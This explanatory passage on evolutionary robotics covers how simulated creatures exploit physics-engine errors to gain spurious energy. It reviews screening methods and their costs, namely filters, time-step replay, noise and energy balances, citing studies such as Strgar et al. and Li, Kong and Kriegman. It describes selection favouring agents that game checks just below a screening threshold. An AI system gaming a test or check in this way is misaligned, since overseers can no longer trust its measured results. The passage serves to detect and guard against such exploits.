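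The second filter removed an average of 0.20% of the robots in a run, and never more than 0.83%. This is one of the few published figures on how often simulated creatures become unstable, and 0.20% of ten million robots is 20,000. The figure does not measure how many robots exploited physics errors, because an unstable robot does not necessarily score well. The filter would also miss a robot that gained the same spurious energy in every round. It did not remove the "leaning towers", tall robots that toppled forward like Sims's early land creatures, because their falls were simulated correctly.

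Strgar and colleagues limited designs for the physical robot to a small grid and two motors, then used a build filter to pick out those that were easiest to make. Such a filter can rule out some of the bodies that physics engines handle worst, such as very thin plates or tiny parts with strong muscles, but it does not test the physics.

Li, Kong and Kriegman (2024), in *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, evolved soft bodies with jointed skeletons. They heavily penalized any design with fewer than two joints or less than 20% bone, which described under 15% of random designs. They also capped motor torque at 6 N·m, let each joint aim for one of five angles within 1.4 radians of its middle position, and updated commands ten times a second. Their engine corrected only 1% of a constraint error per step. These limits make violent twitching harder, although the angle limit was meant to protect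 the soft tissue from extreme deformation and the fixed set of angles was meant to make training more stable. The paper describes no cap on speed and no filter for unstable runs.

Both studies scored a robot by its best result, over 35 rounds of training in one and 40 simulated episodes in the other. This increases the benefit of rare errors. If a robot triggers a faulty contact in 1% of its attempts, the chance that its best result includes one is about 30% over 35 attempts and 33% over 40. Averaging the attempts would shrink the benefit. Scoring by the worst attempt would nearly remove it, but would penalise robots that learn slowly.

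Small random changes to the starting position or the time step would have a similar effect on errors that depend on exact timing. A walker whose feet always land at the point in a time step where it gains energy would lose that advantage if the step length varied by 10% at random. Such noise does little against errors that add energy at any step length, such as those of explicit Euler integration. Neither study describes adding noise for this purpose. The clearest recent precaution against fast switching is the limit on command changes in *Investigating Premature Convergence*.

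### What the screening costs

The most obvious drawback of screening is the extra computing time. Replaying a creature at half and a quarter of the normal time step takes six times as long as its original test. In a generation of 300 creatures, replaying the top 60 would add the equivalent of 360 tests and more than double the length of the run. Replaying only the top three would add 6%, or about 15 to 30 minutes to one of Taylor and Massey's runs of 4 to 8 hours. An energy balance takes much less computing, since the engine has already calculated most of the numbers it needs.

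Testing only the winner, at the end of the run, takes even less computation, but by then most of the population may descend from a creature that exploited the error. The researcher would then have to repair the engine and start again.

Screening can also remove valid but unusual movements. A speed cap excludes a leg that releases stored elastic energy quickly. A limit on reversals might exclude Miconi and Channon's bouncers, which may not have exploited any physics error. Filters against sudden changes in score can remove robots that learn well. Strgar and colleagues show robots whose performance collapsed during training and then recovered, and a stricter threshold would have removed them. None of these studies reports how many valid creatures its filters discarded.

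The third drawback is that selection favors creatures that gain spurious energy just under the threshold, as with the speed limit discussed earlier. If a program tolerates spurious energy of up to 5% of actuator work, a swimmer gains at most 2.5% in speed where drag is proportional to speed, and 1.6% where drag grows with the square of speed. Even a gain this small can determine which of several near copies is selected.

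This last drawback has been argued but not documented. No researcher appears to have reported a population of simulated bodies that clustered just below a screening threshold. The nearest documented case, Ofria's digital organisms, did not involve simulated physics.

The researcher can reduce the pressure without waiting for that evidence. One way is to replace the threshold with a penalty that subtracts more distance from a creature's score for each joule of spurious energy than that joule could add. Another is to reserve one test for finished runs. Selection cannot adapt creatures to this test because it doesn't affect which of them reproduce. This protection weakens if the researcher repeats the breeding until a winner passes, because the test then selects among runs.
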